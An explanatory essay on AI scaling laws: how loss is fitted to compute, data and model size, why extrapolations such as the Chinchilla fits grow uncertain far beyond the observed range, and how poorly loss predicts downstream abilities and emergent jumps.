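# Scaling Laws and the Limits of Predicting AI Beyond Human Level

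## The steps from a scaling law to a forecast

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that give an AI model's error as a function of the model's size, the amount of data it learns from, or the computing power used to train it. Machine-learning researchers noticed in the 2010s that this error falls in a regular way as those quantities grow, and developers soon began using the pattern to plan larger models. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and estimate how well a much larger model should perform before paying to train it. Forecasters use the same curves to try to predict what AI systems will be able to do years from now, including after those systems outperform the people making the forecast.

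A forecast of that kind needs four inferences:

1. From computing power to loss. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text it has not seen. The forecaster estimates how far it will fall when developers train with, say, a hundred times more computing power.
2. From loss to performance on tasks. A model that predicts text better may also write better programs or find more errors in a proof, but the loss figure does not come with a list of such abilities.
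3. From there to performance above the best humans. People can no longer serve as the yardstick, and it was at this point that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge found that plain extrapolation of technology gave out.
4. From ability to effects in the world, such as changes in employment or in the pace of science.

These inferences rest on different kinds of evidence, so confidence in one does not carry over to the next. Developers have measured loss, a single well-defined number, on many models. Observations of AI systems well above the best humans are few and come from particular fields such as chess. As a made-up example, someone who is 95 per cent sure about loss, and then 70, 50 and 50 per cent sure of the later inferences provided the earlier ones hold, should be about 17 per cent sure of the whole chain. Progress could continue even if the chain fails, because ability can also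 rise in ways that do not depend on lower loss.

### Loss and the curves fitted to it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is lower when it gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. These losses are then averaged over all the tokens in the test text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, while 0.9 gives about 0.11 and 0.1 gives about 2.30. For a passage of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the average loss is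 about 0.77.

Many publications instead give perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats prediction as equivalent to compression, since a good predictor makes it possible to store a text in fewer bits. A token with probability 0.5 takes one bit. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes out of this one simple process.

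A loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text it was measured on. OpenAI's published figures come from a fixed sample of its own code. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that scores vary with the test data and with how the text is cut into tokens, which makes it difficult to compare developers.

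Loss also reflects only part of a model's training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict a very large body of text, which gives it broad knowledge. The result is called a base model, and the loss they report is for this model. In post-training, they shape how the model acts, using methods such as showing it examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning at all.

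The usual scaling law for loss is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same factor, apart from a floor that no model can get below. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 from early work on vision, language and audio. At those exponents, a tenfold increase cuts the loss by 15 to 55 per cent, depending on the task.

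### The observed range

Every fitted curve is based on measurements that cover some span of values, called the observed range. Extrapolation means using the curve to make predictions outside that range.

A child is 110 cm tall at five and 140 cm at ten, having grown about 6 cm each year. A straight line fits these measurements almost perfectly and would predict the child's height at eleven well, but it gives a height of 2.6 metres at thirty. The line may also be too low during adolescence, because most children grow faster than 6 cm a year for a time before they stop. Neither change can be predicted from the measurements between five and ten alone, and measuring the child more often or more precisely in those years would not help, because many different curves fit the same points and separate only after them. Choosing among those curves requires other knowledge, such as the growth records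 of adults or the biology of bone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and warns that they may break down at levels of computing power or data beyond current experience (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It also notes that the pattern has held across a millionfold increase in model size, or six factors of ten, and now extends to systems whose training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After six factors of ten, a good fit gives reasonable grounds for extrapolating by one more. Those grounds weaken as the extrapolation gets longer, and the fit itself does not show how quickly.

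### From loss to tasks

Loss measures how well a model predicts tokens, not how well it completes work, so forecasters need separate measures of ability. The evaluation group METR introduced one such measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

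The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark results into one score per AI model. The spacing of its scale depends on the statistical model used to calculate the scores, so a ten-point gain does not correspond to any fixed amount of extra work done.

Loss carries information about ability. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, calls it an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity over successive generations of models. But Lorica also notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from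 reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader estimate of the same effect, using open-weight models, which anyone can download. With loss held constant, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores rose overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Someone tracking only loss would have missed that improvement. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to the leading closed models.

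Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trace the difficulty to the claims themselves. The claim that loss falls as a power law of computing power is testable, because a flattening curve would refute it. The further claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls does not specify which abilities or when, so no particular observation could count against it. A forecaster who wants to use the good record of loss curves to support a prediction about abilities has to name the abilities in advance.

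### Laws in computing power and trends over time

A scaling law has computing power, data or model size on its horizontal axis. Many of the best-known charts of AI progress show a trend over time instead. Such a trend reflects both a scaling law and how fast developers increase these inputs.

The trend in loss over time can change even if the law linking loss to computing power stays the same. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it increases tenfold every 17 months. If budgets tightened and growth fell to twofold a year, the same increase would take 40 months, and loss would fall less than half as fast. Better algorithms can steepen the trend without extra spending, because they lower the loss reached with a given amount of computing power.

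In a recent example, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's loss figures against release dates and fitted two straight lines, with a break (a change in slope) in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break, and by about 0.156 a year after it. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 14 per cent a year after it.

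A chart with dates on the horizontal axis cannot show whether OpenAI moved faster along its old curve or found a better one. A pseudonymous forum commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects some of both. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and more computing power at nearly the same time. The commenter offers this as the default explanation, without claiming certainty. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the two. The measurement is also in some doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports, but does not share, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artefact.

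Trends in measured ability have changed slope too. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, roughly when models that reason step by step before answering came into use. The group calls a projection of its overall trend a "naive forecast", which is fair because the projection extends past patterns in spending, research, training methods and everything else that affected the scores.

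### Human level as a band

Human level means the performance of skilled people on a stated task. It is a range, because skilled people differ and because a system can be above all of them on one task and below most of them on another. Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems' abilities as "jagged" because models that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard in 2025 still struggled to count the objects in an image. The time allowed also matters. On one benchmark of AI research engineering, agents did better than humans on two-hour tasks but worse on eight-hour ones.

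Newer models have moved these boundaries, but their performance is still uneven. In METR's November 2026 results, models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

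A model's time horizon also depends on the required success rate. In 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about two and a half hours at a success rate of 50 per cent, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80 per cent. So no one can check a claim that AI has passed human level unless it specifies a task, a comparison group and a required success rate.

The measurements become less reliable towards the top of the band, because METR has few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long a person would need for them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The scale cannot cover tasks that no person can complete, because there is no human working time to measure.

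### From ability to effects

Even with a sound forecast of a model's abilities, we would not know what people will do with them. Bengio and colleagues write that even if benchmark performance were easy to predict, its effects in the world would still be highly uncertain, partly because researchers poorly understand how the two are related. Scaling laws predict technical measures, which are not what customers pay for. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved in line with the scaling laws.

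The delay between AI gaining an ability and people widely using it varies greatly by field. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. In healthcare, systems that reach human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings have often taken another three to five years to come into widespread use, while regulators approve them, hospitals fit them into clinical routines and physicians learn to work with them. A forecaster who knew exactly how accurate next year's models would be at diagnosis would still have to estimate this delay.

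## How well scaling laws for loss hold outside the data they were fitted to

Most researchers make the first inference, from computing power to loss, using a formula popularized by DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022).

### The formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from a set of training runs.

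E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have on this kind of text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Several words could reasonably follow "I really like", for example, and the preceding words don't determine which one the writer chose. The model-size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. These two terms add up to the reducible loss. If α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters shrinks the model-size term by about 21 per cent and leaves the data term unchanged.

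The power law in computing power follows from this formula. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model means fewer tokens. Replacing D by C/(6N) gives

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

The best model size is where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. So under the best split the model-size term and the data term keep a constant ratio as the budget grows. Solving for the two quantities gives N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula makes both terms fall at the same rate:

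L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

K is a constant that depends on A, B, α and β. The result holds only if developers keep adjusting the split between model size and data. If they fixed the model size and only added data, the loss would level off at E + A/N^α. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, γ is about 0.155, so ten times the computing power removes about 30 per cent of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the computing power.

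### Why uncertainty grows with distance

Suppose a forecaster knows the irreducible loss and the loss at the edge of the observed range, but has the exponent γ wrong by a small amount δ. At r times the largest observed budget, the forecast of the reducible loss is wrong by a factor of r^δ, or e^(δ ln r), so the error in the exponent is multiplied by the logarithm of r. If δ is 0.02, the reducible loss is off by about 5 per cent at ten times the largest budget, 10 per cent at a hundred times and 20 per cent at ten thousand times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) plots this widening error as a band for a set of synthetic runs, on the assumption that the irreducible loss and the power law are both correct.

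This growth is slow, and the reducible loss is shrinking. The error from a wrong exponent, measured in units of loss, therefore rises until r reaches e^(1/γ), which is about 640 when γ is 0.155, and then falls.

An error in E, the irreducible loss, has a different effect. Within the observed range, the other constants compensate for it, so the curve still passes through the points. This compensation shrinks as the reducible loss shrinks. Far enough beyond that range, the forecast is little more than the estimate of E, so it is wrong by almost the whole error in E.

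E is also the constant that training runs determine least accurately, because no run's loss comes close to it. Over a limited range, a high floor with a steep decline looks almost the same as a low floor with a gentle one. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) fitted a single power law to the same set of runs several times, changing only how high the floor could go. The exponent was 0.048 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.074 with a floor of 1.05.

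### Two fits to the same experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues based their constants on more than 400 models. Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce them. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and computing power from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The original constants, to four decimal places where available, give

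L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

and the replication gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table shows the results of both formulas for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and for a hypothetical model with 100 times as many parameters and tokens. Training the hypothetical model would take 10,000 times as much computing power.

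| | Original fit | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla: model-size term | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla: data term | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| **Chinchilla: total loss** | **1.92** | **1.97** |
| 100 times both: model-size term | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 100 times both: data term | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| **100 times both: total loss** | **1.75** | **1.85** |

The gap between the forecasts roughly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.10, and at still larger scales it would approach 0.12, the difference between the two floors. For the imaginary model, E accounts for 97 per cent of the loss in the original fit and 98 per cent in the replication. Under the original constants, a model with about 12 times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens would reach a loss of 1.80, but under the replication's constants no model could, because the floor is higher than that.

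Part of the difference arose because the software used for the original fit stopped before reaching the best answer. Besiroglu and colleagues found this error, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed it. The published paper had also rounded the constants, and with the rounded values Chinchilla's loss comes out at 1.94. The stated uncertainty was much too small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs model size, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

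Correcting the mistake still leaves wide uncertainty. The replication estimates B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, and its standard error for E is 0.03. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for all the curves that fit a set of runs about equally well. On synthetic data, two curves came within 1 per cent of the best possible fit, but at 300 times the observed range they differed by a factor of 75 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. On four real sets of runs, including the reconstructed DeepMind data, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's answer differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard method missed the best fit by between 2 and 180 per cent.

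Those factors correspond to smaller errors in loss, because the curve is nearly flat that far out. For the hypothetical model in the table, the original constants imply that cutting the loss by another 0.01 takes about 3.5 times the computing power. A small error in the predicted loss can therefore mean a large error in the computing power needed to reach a given loss.

### Forecasts that came true

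OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known successful extrapolation. Shortly after training began, and without using any results from that run, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It fitted a power law with an irreducible term to smaller models trained with a thousand to ten thousand times less computing power. GPT-4's measured loss was very close to the prediction. Outsiders cannot repeat the fit because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and computing power. This was also a single forecast, and OpenAI would have had less reason to publicise it if it had failed.

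In a more detailed test from particle physics, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026, *Predict before you train*) trained models to classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in an accelerator. They fitted the standard formula to 136 small runs, then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times the computing power of the largest run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at worst.

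However, the five measured losses all lie between 0.758 and 0.786. A guess of 0.772 for every model would have been within 2 per cent each time, with an average error of 1.1 per cent. The formula did about four times better than that guess, even though the guess was chosen using the measured losses.

The physics forecast succeeded even though the fit barely constrained the irreducible loss, which could have been anywhere from 0 to about 0.2. Most of the 0.76 loss was still reducible, so the irreducible part had little effect on the forecast. Text is harder to forecast in this respect, because the irreducible loss made up about nine-tenths of Chinchilla's loss under either set of constants in the table.

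The open research group Marin has run a similar test on text, with a suite of 88 models called Delphi. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting the suite's seven largest runs from the 81 smaller ones. The largest run used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The Delphi team's advance forecast of the loss was off by 0.018 on average, while the standard formula, fitted to the same 81 runs, was off by 0.149. These correspond to errors in perplexity of about 2 per cent for the team's forecast and 16 per cent for the formula.

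The most accurate method in the comparison used a general-purpose statistical model to correct the formula's errors, and its average error was 0.009. Its error rose from 0.005 at 10²¹ operations to 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the Delphi models learned from a mostly English mixture of web text. They all shared one training recipe, so the result is evidence about extrapolating within a recipe.

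A formula that fits large training runs well after the fact may still have predicted them poorly in advance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) showed this on DeepMind's runs. The standard formula matched the largest runs closely when it was fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to runs with at most a fiftieth of the compute of those it had to predict, its predictions were clearly worse, and they deteriorated further as the gap widened. Li and Maddison's alternative represents training as a noisy descent towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical surface. It predicted losses at up to 1,000 times the compute budget it was fitted to, though the largest of these models had only 2 billion parameters.

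Changing the form of the equation can also improve extrapolation, and this seems to matter most when measurements are sparse. The standard formula adds separate effects for model size and data, while *Skaling* (2026) lets the two interact. On one collection of runs, allowing the interaction cut the error of the farthest extrapolation about sixfold when the formulas were fitted to an L-shaped subset of the grid of model sizes and data amounts. When they were fitted to the full grid, the two formulas were almost equally accurate.

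### How to divide a budget

The most expensive failure of extrapolation so far concerned how to divide computing power between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, set out the first widely used scaling laws for loss in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

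For a hundredfold increase in computing budget, these rules differ by a factor of three in both model size and amount of data. Developers had largely followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of tasks.

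Kaplan's team correctly predicted that loss would keep falling with scale. Their error was in how to split compute between model size and training data, and it came largely from relying on small experiments, most with fewer than 100 million parameters. They also used one schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for runs of every length, which gave short runs a higher loss than necessary. Later researchers identified other causes, including how the team counted the parameters that store the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. DeepMind's rule has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it under a range of changes to the original analysis.

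Kaplan's team also noticed that its own laws could not all be true. Under the law for computing power, loss falls as C^(−0.050). Under the law for data, loss falls as D^(−0.095), and with the recommended split, the number of tokens D grows only as about C^0.26. Multiplying the last two exponents shows that the available data would let loss fall only as about C^(−0.03). The law for computing power must therefore eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allows.

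The team estimated that the crossing would come at about 10²⁴ operations, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. It concluded that the laws must break down before that point. Gopher's training run took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within that margin, and later runs have gone far beyond it. The team could tell from the equations alone that at least one of them had a limited range, but not which one would fail or what would replace it.

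### Small models and independent estimates

Failures like this have led many researchers to distrust laws fitted to small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the laws exist at small scale but poor tuning hides them. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and saved those with 268 million for the final test.

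Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each model size and fitted a scaling law to the best results. With four combinations no scaling law was visible, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256, far more than most researchers try.

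Small models need a more thorough search because good settings are rarer for them. Among randomly chosen combinations, 7.9 per cent came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A light search therefore raises the loss of small models more than that of large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted curve. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate during training improved the law much further.

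Lourie and colleagues then repeated the exercise with independent samples, fitting each law to 128 runs at sizes of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data and diverged beyond it. Estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly between samples, so each curve's predictions far beyond the data mostly reflected chance variation in its sample. Every sample came from the same kind of model, trained in the same way, so sampling error alone was enough to make the forecasts diverge.

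Assumptions about irreducible loss can reverse a practical conclusion. The team compared two language model designs, pre-norm, which rescales the signals passing between layers before each layer's main calculation, and post-norm, which rescales them afterwards. Pre-norm did better over the sizes tested. When the team fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves crossed, which suggested that post-norm would do better at some larger scale. When the team assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. The team could not tell from the measurements which assumption was right, and preferred the conclusion closest to the data.

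More small runs would reduce this sampling error, and they take little compute. When data grows in proportion to model size, one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. But runs packed into a narrow range of sizes reveal little about the slope, however many there are. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes, with the most careful tuning at those where errors most affect the extrapolated loss.

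### Breaks that have not begun

The errors described so far arise even when loss follows a single power law, but in some sets of runs it doesn't. Ferbach and colleagues trained models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and found that a single power law overestimated the loss at the large end and underestimated it at the small end. Fitting a sum of two power laws, one steep and one gradual, removed almost all of that mismatch and lowered the estimated loss floor from about 1.05 to 0.11.

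The two equations disagree tenfold about the floor, but their forecasts stay close far beyond the largest budget. At 10,000 times that budget, the constants published for AdamW, a standard training method, give a loss of about 1.78 with one power law and 1.85 with two. Even at a million times, the difference is under 0.1, because the gradual term falls so slowly that the loss is still far above the low floor. How far a forecast can extend before the floor dominates it varies widely, depending on how quickly the reducible loss runs out.

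Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a more general equation in 2023, the broken neural scaling law, which can change slope any number of times. With one break, the reducible loss is

b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where x is the scale, such as the amount of computing power. Well below d, the loss falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. A positive c₁ makes the decline steeper after the break, and a negative one makes it shallower.

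When x is much smaller than d, the bracket is almost exactly 1, and c₁ has no visible effect. For example, suppose a fairly sharp break (f = 0.5) lies at ten times the scale of the largest run. The break lowers that run's reducible loss by 0.05 per cent if c₁ is 0.1 and raises it by 0.05 per cent if c₁ is −0.1. Ordinary differences between training runs would hide either change. At a thousand times the scale of the largest run, the reducible loss would be 37 per cent below the old trend if c₁ is 0.1 and 58 per cent above it if c₁ is −0.1.

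A more gradual break affects the loss earlier. With f = 2 and c₁ = 0.1, the reducible loss at the largest run would already be about 5 per cent below the old power law. But a fit could account for much of that difference by changing the exponent or the floor, so it might not look like the start of a break.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the equation to several quantities that change together, including model size, data, training steps and hyperparameters. Their equation can describe losses that rise again, such as when a model is trained on too little data too many times and starts to memorise it. The standard formula cannot, because the loss it predicts can only fall. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than earlier equations on the same tasks, including one case where several quantities each grew by a factor of ten.

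Such an equation helps when the measurements already contain a break or its beginning. It cannot locate a break that doesn't affect the measurements, since every value of d far enough beyond the data fits equally well. A fitted curve also doesn't predict changes of method, and such a change is one possible explanation for the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

### What theories of scaling add

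A theory that explained the exponents could provide knowledge that curve fitting lacks. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for data from two properties of text. Correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−c). The next token also becomes easier to predict given more of the preceding text, and the improvement still available after n preceding tokens shrinks as n^(−g).

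A model can use a distant token only if its correlation with the next one stands out from the random noise in the training data. That noise falls as P^(−1/2), where P is the number of training tokens. Setting the correlation at distance n, which falls as n^(−c), equal to the noise shows that the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2c)). Substituting this distance into n^(−g), the reducible loss with n tokens of context, gives a loss that falls as P^(−g/(2c)). Both exponents come from the text, so the prediction has no adjustable parameters. It closely matched the measured losses of two types of model on two small datasets, simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

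The theory requires that data be the limiting factor, that the model be able to read further back than the usable distance, and that it learn to exploit nearby text faster than that distance grows. A researcher can check these conditions before extrapolating, but they do not guarantee that the correlations keep weakening at the same rate over much longer distances. The estimate of g comes from the early part of its curve. The theory also predicts how fast the loss approaches its floor, but not the value of the floor.

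Another kind of explanation treats learning as collecting many separate facts or patterns, some common and some very rare. Zhao and Ren show that if the frequency and importance of these patterns both follow power laws, the loss does too. If the number of patterns is finite, the power law eventually ends, and the remaining loss from unseen patterns then falls exponentially. Where the power law ends depends on the number of patterns, which nobody has measured for natural language.

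## Whether loss predicts which abilities appear

A forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly would still have to work out what a model with that loss could do. Predicting abilities from loss is less reliable than predicting loss from computing power. Loss is an average over all tokens, so the few that matter for a particular ability may barely affect it.

The same average loss is compatible with many different sets of abilities. In a hypothetical text, one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument. If the probability a model assigns to each of those tokens rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the loss on them falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.002. Slightly better guesses about punctuation, or knowledge of more rare facts, could lower the average by the same amount.

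Small errors in predicted loss also become larger errors in predicted task scores. If a task has n steps, each with loss ℓ, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the probability of success is e^(−nℓ). If a forecast of ℓ is too high by 0.02, the predicted success rate is 18 per cent too low for a ten-step task and 86 per cent too low for a hundred-step one.

### How often task scores follow loss

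Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). Downstream tasks are those a model performs after learning to predict text, such as answering questions. In the best case, the score y on such a task follows

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the model's loss on a chosen validation text and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate for each task. A forecaster can extend a curve like this to lower losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

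- inverse, where scores get worse as loss falls
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction along the way
- noisy, where scores improve but scatter widely
- trendless
- breakthrough, where scores stay low and then climb steeply.

How well loss predicts ability also depends on the validation text. Researchers comparing models trained on different collections have to measure loss on the same text, and they have no agreed way to choose it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes computer code. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss when the validation text was C4. When it was a sample of 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a set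 of conversational questions, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. This is likely because training on code lowers a model's loss on code more than it improves its reading of English.

Even the shape of a curve can differ between experiments. Gadre's team and a later project by Ian Magnusson and colleagues used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's, where the questions offered more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was clearer in Gadre's experiments, which covered a wider range of losses.

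The BoolQ case suggests that the 39 per cent figure partly reflects which models the researchers had. The second project's models had at most a billion parameters, and models of that size do little better than chance on many tasks. The figure is therefore not the probability that a forecast for a leading model will succeed. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better methods may make forecasting less difficult, just as training neural networks was once notoriously difficult and later became routine. For now, a forecaster has to check that performance on a task improves smoothly before extending its curve.

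### Abrupt abilities and the choice of metric

Breakthrough curves are central to a dispute over emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines these as abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. On such tasks, models below a certain size score close to chance, so a forecaster who tests only small models gets no warning that the ability will appear.

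Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness comes from the metric, the rule for turning answers into a score. If a ten-step calculation counts as correct only when every step is right, and mistakes at different steps are independent, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.8 gets 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of its answers right. Raising per-step accuracy to 0.95 lifts the score to 60 per cent, while an equal gain from 0.5 to 0.65 lifts it only from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent will score zero about nine times in ten. A chart of complete answers therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though per-step accuracy improves throughout.

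If Schaeffer's team is right about a task, a forecaster can predict the jump by scoring the individual steps. The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, because a model that is right 60 per cent of the time is much more useful to them than one that is right 11 per cent of the time. Scoring the steps works only if the forecaster can divide the task into steps and small models already get some of them right. The first condition fails for a proof that no one has found, because nobody can list its steps. The tenth power is also only a rough guide, because a model that checks its own work can recover from a mistake.

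Changing the metric does not smooth every curve. Lourie and colleagues point to work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent". In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues offered another explanation for such jumps, that performance on a task stays near chance until loss falls below a threshold and then begins to climb. If so, loss would be the right quantity to watch. But a forecaster can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it, so the finding is more useful for explaining past jumps than for predicting new ones.

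### Forecasts of scores that came close

The best recent results come from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They proposed that

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as zero.

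This formula produces the slow start and steep middle of a breakthrough curve without any break. Suppose that tenfold more computing power halves −log Q. Each tenfold increase then replaces the score with its square root, so a score of 1 per cent rises to 10, 32, 56, 75 and then 87 per cent. The largest gain, about 25 points, comes in the middle. Taking the logarithm has the same effect here as scoring the steps did in the ten-step example, because it turns a product of many probabilities into a sum.

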